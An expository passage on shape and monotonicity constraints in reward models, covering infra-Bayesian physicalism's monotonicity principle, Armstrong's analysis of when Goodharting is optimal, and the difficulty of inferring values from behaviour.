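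Missing context can make a sensible rule conflict with accurate data. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. If its students are as able as students with a 3.5 elsewhere, a model whose only input is grades will correctly predict more success at 2.7 than at 3.0. A monotonicity constraint would then have to lower the scores of that university's students, raise the scores of students with averages just above 2.7, or both. It would protect students from being penalized for better grades, but would disadvantage those whose university never gave them a better grade. Adding the university as an input would remove the conflict, because the rule would then compare only students at the same university.

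### When other things are never equal

People often qualify a value with "other things equal", and a monotonicity constraint contains the same qualification. In practice, however, changing one feature usually changes others. If a student's choices move several features at once, the total change in the score is approximately

change in r = Σᵢ (∂r/∂xᵢ) × (change in xᵢ).

A reward model can have the right sign on every slope and still score a worse outcome higher. Suppose a model rewards both grade average g and course difficulty c, as its designers intended. A student swaps a hard course for an easy one, which raises g by 0.4 and lowers c by 1. The score rises if 0.4 × ∂r/∂g is larger than ∂r/∂c, so the model may encourage students to avoid hard courses. Monotonicity constraints on g and c would not prevent this, because they fix only the sign of each slope.

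A scaled dominance constraint would prevent students from earning a higher reward by switching to an easier course, if designers required ∂r/∂c ≥ 0.4 × ∂r/∂g, where r is the reward, c is the course's difficulty and g is the student's grade. But the figure 0.4 describes how much grades rise when a course is easier, which is a fact about students and universities. If some students' grades rise by 0.8, the designers must either double the rate or accept that those students will benefit from switching. They must also decide that no student should benefit from switching, even though an easier course might leave someone time to care for a sick parent.

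Prima facie duties leave the same gap, since they too give directions without weights.

### What a wrong constraint costs

A correct monotonicity constraint caps the reward of bad outcomes that nobody has recorded, but a wrong one sets a minimum reward for them. Suppose designers believe that more warnings always improve a medical answer. Their data include no answers with more than two warnings, and answers with two warnings earn 5 points. Every model that satisfies the constraint and fits the data must then give at least 5 points to an answer with four warnings, even though the intended reward is 0.

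More data can correct only part of the error. Suppose annotators later judge answers with zero to four warnings equally often, and the intended rewards are 0, 4, 5, 3 and 0. The closest non-decreasing function, in squared error, is 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding a third or fourth warning now leaves the reward unchanged when it should lower it, so any small reward for length would lead the policy to add both. The model also no longer rewards two warnings more than one.

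Engineers can look for signs that a constraint conflicts with what people prefer. If annotators consistently prefer two warnings to four, a model that can never rank two above four can assign that preference a probability of at most 50%. When the model's predictions stay near 50% on a cluster of comparisons that people find easy, that is a reason to re-examine the constraint.

If a soft constraint assumes the wrong direction, contrary data override it where such data exist. Outside the range of the data, its penalty still pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

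Engineers could also fit an unconstrained model first and see where it violates the rule. A violation supported by a hundred examples may be noise, but one supported by a hundred thousand probably means that either the annotators are biased or the rule is wrong. Engineers cannot tell which from the data. Someone who imposes a constraint to correct biased judgements, as in the CV example, has already decided to trust the rule over the judgements, so they cannot use those judgements to test the rule.

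### A theory that could not count suffering as bad

Designers can also exclude a value without meaning to. The clearest example comes from infra-Bayesian physicalism (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent could reason about a universe that contains the agent itself.

An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over what might be true. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them, judges each action by its expected result under the distribution least favourable to it, and chooses the action that does best. In the physicalist version, the agent cares about which computations the universe runs and what they output. A person's life and a perfect simulation of it both count as computations. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

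The original theory had a constraint called the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse. Let H be a happy life and S a miserable one. The agent's loss, which it tries to minimise, must satisfy

loss(nothing) ≥ loss(S) ≥ loss(S and H), and loss(nothing) ≥ loss(H) ≥ loss(S and H).

An empty universe is therefore the worst possible outcome, or tied for worst. The agent may be indifferent to adding S to a universe, but it cannot prefer that universe without S. Many people would say that a life of nothing but torture is worse than no life, but no loss function that satisfies the principle can represent their view.

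In an interview with Filan (2022), *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that this rule comes from a limit on what the agent can know. Nobody adopted it because they thought it was good ethics. The agent can become certain that a program is running but never that it isn't, because its description of the universe might leave out finer detail, and something smaller than quantum fields could be running the program. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it acts as if any program it dislikes is already running and nothing it does can change that.

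The number of copies does not matter in this theory either. Suppose the agent tried to assign −10 to S. In the worst case S is already running somewhere, so the total already includes −10, and creating another instance adds nothing. If creating it also brought an unrelated benefit worth 1, the agent would create it anyway. Kosoy called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework, and said she did not think it was well understood.

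Defenders could reply that resources are limited, so an agent that values happy lives would seldom spend them on miserable ones. This works when S and H compete for the same computer, but it fails when suffering is a by-product of something the agent wants, because preventing the suffering would then take effort and bring no gain. Defenders could also accept the principle and revise the intuition, for instance by saying that only a person's best-off future copy matters, but that asks people to give up a strong conviction to keep a mathematical property. A third reply is that the theory describes an ideal artificial reasoner rather than human values, but an agent with this limitation still could not adopt the values of the people it worked for.

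The best reply was *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which changes the theory's definitions to remove the requirement, with mathematics credited to Kosoy. The new definitions start from the possibilities that involve the least computation among those that fit the agent's beliefs about physics. The agent can now conclude that a program is not running, so it can prefer that outcome.

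The post acknowledges a drawback of this change. Narrowing an agent's beliefs about the world should not add new possibilities about which computations are running, but under the new definitions it can. In the post's example, there is one physical state and a computation with two possible results. An agent that knows nothing about the result concludes that the computation is not running, but once it becomes sure of the result, it concludes that the computation is running. It is unclear whether this matters in practice. According to the post, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a theory of learning for these agents. Even with such a theory, someone would still have to specify which programs count as suffering.

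### Diminishing returns and uncertainty about values

Designers who distrust any single statement of what people value could keep several candidate rewards and give each a probability. An agent might still pursue only the most likely candidate. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong examines when this is a mistake. Goodharting means optimising a proxy so hard that it stops serving the goal behind it.

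Armstrong's example is a robot on a short row of squares. One candidate reward function rewards each turn spent on the left square, and the other rewards each turn spent on the right. The robot assigns a slightly higher probability to the left candidate and cannot learn more about which is correct. Its best policy is to go left and stay there. Armstrong argues that even someone whose values matched the right candidate would have approved this policy before knowing which candidate would turn out more probable, because moving back and forth wastes the turns in between.

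This conclusion depends on each turn being worth as much as the last. Suppose the robot has 100 turns, the left candidate has probability 0.6, travel takes no time, and n turns on a square are worth √n in total. The robot then maximises

0.6√n + 0.4√(100 − n),

and does best with about 69 turns on the left and 31 on the right. The expected value is 7.2, compared with 6 for staying on the left. If the right-hand candidate is the true one, the outcome is worth about 5.6 instead of nothing. Armstrong proves less than an even split, but he shows that in his version, with mildly diminishing returns and a discount on later turns, the best policy keeps returning to both squares for ever.

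He thinks this explains much of the fear of Goodharting. People know that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as a world with both, but they often reason about reward functions under which it would be just as good. A shape constraint can add this knowledge by requiring every candidate reward function to have diminishing returns.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that diminishing returns could make an incomplete proxy more harmful. This seems to contradict Armstrong's argument, but his robot has the true reward among its candidates. If every candidate leaves out fun, diminishing returns to friendship give the robot no reason to produce fun. One of Armstrong's conditions is that the candidates include the ideal reward and that it isn't penalized for its complexity. He considers this condition the hardest to ensure.

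The rate at which returns diminish also matters. A commenter on the post pointed out that this rate may be hard to infer, and that if we average over several candidate rewards, the one whose returns diminish most slowly dominates. At 10,000 turns, for example, a reward that grows as n^0.5 is worth 100 and one that grows as n^0.9 is worth almost 4,000. Armstrong's answer was to rescale the candidates. If each has a maximum of 1, the n^0.9 reward no longer dominates merely because its numbers are larger.

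Rescaling does not help when one candidate's gain is the other's loss. Armstrong's example is a conflict between keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is what matters. Suppose one candidate, with probability 0.6, assigns n new lives a value of √n, while the other assigns −0.01 to the suffering in each life. The best compromise is 5,625 new lives, worth +75 to the first candidate and −56 to the second. Diminishing returns keep the number finite, but unlike in the example of the robot with two squares, no compromise gives both candidates something, because any new life is a loss under the second.

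### Can simple constraints recover values from behaviour?

What people do is an obvious source of candidates, but behaviour reflects both a person's values and the way they turn values into action, including their mistakes. Call the values R and the process p, so that p(R) is the behaviour. A person who pursues R competently behaves exactly like one who values −R and always chooses what they value least. Unlimited observation cannot separate these two explanations, and a preference for simple explanations hardly helps, because reversing both the values and the choice rule adds almost no complexity.

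An optimist can respond that simplicity is only one constraint and that others might work. For example, designers could record actions that people took, such as drinking their tea, and actions they avoided, such as pouring it on the floor. They would then look for a pair (p, R) that does well on all of the following:

- p(R) predicts the recorded behaviour;
- R is higher for the actions people took than for those they avoided;
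- p and R are both simple.

The condition on R works like a sign restriction and rules out the reversed explanation, in which the tea drinker would rather have poured the tea away.

The condition on R can also rule out the true explanation. Suppose a man smokes twenty cigarettes a day and wishes he didn't. One explanation is that he values smoking and acts on it. Another is that he values his health and gives in to cravings. Both predict that he smokes twenty a day. The first satisfies the condition every time he lights a cigarette, while the second violates it and also needs a more complicated p. Designers who apply the condition and prefer a simpler p should therefore conclude that he wants to smoke.

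The failure of this rule doesn't prove that every simple rule will fail, so an optimist can propose another. A sceptic will want to see each new rule written out in full, because that is usually when the difficulty appears. To represent the smoker's values correctly, a rule has to treat lighting a cigarette as a mistake and drinking tea as a choice, although he does both every day. The designers could ask him whether he wants to stop smoking, but they would then be relying on his answer instead of his behaviour, and would have to decide when to trust people's answers.
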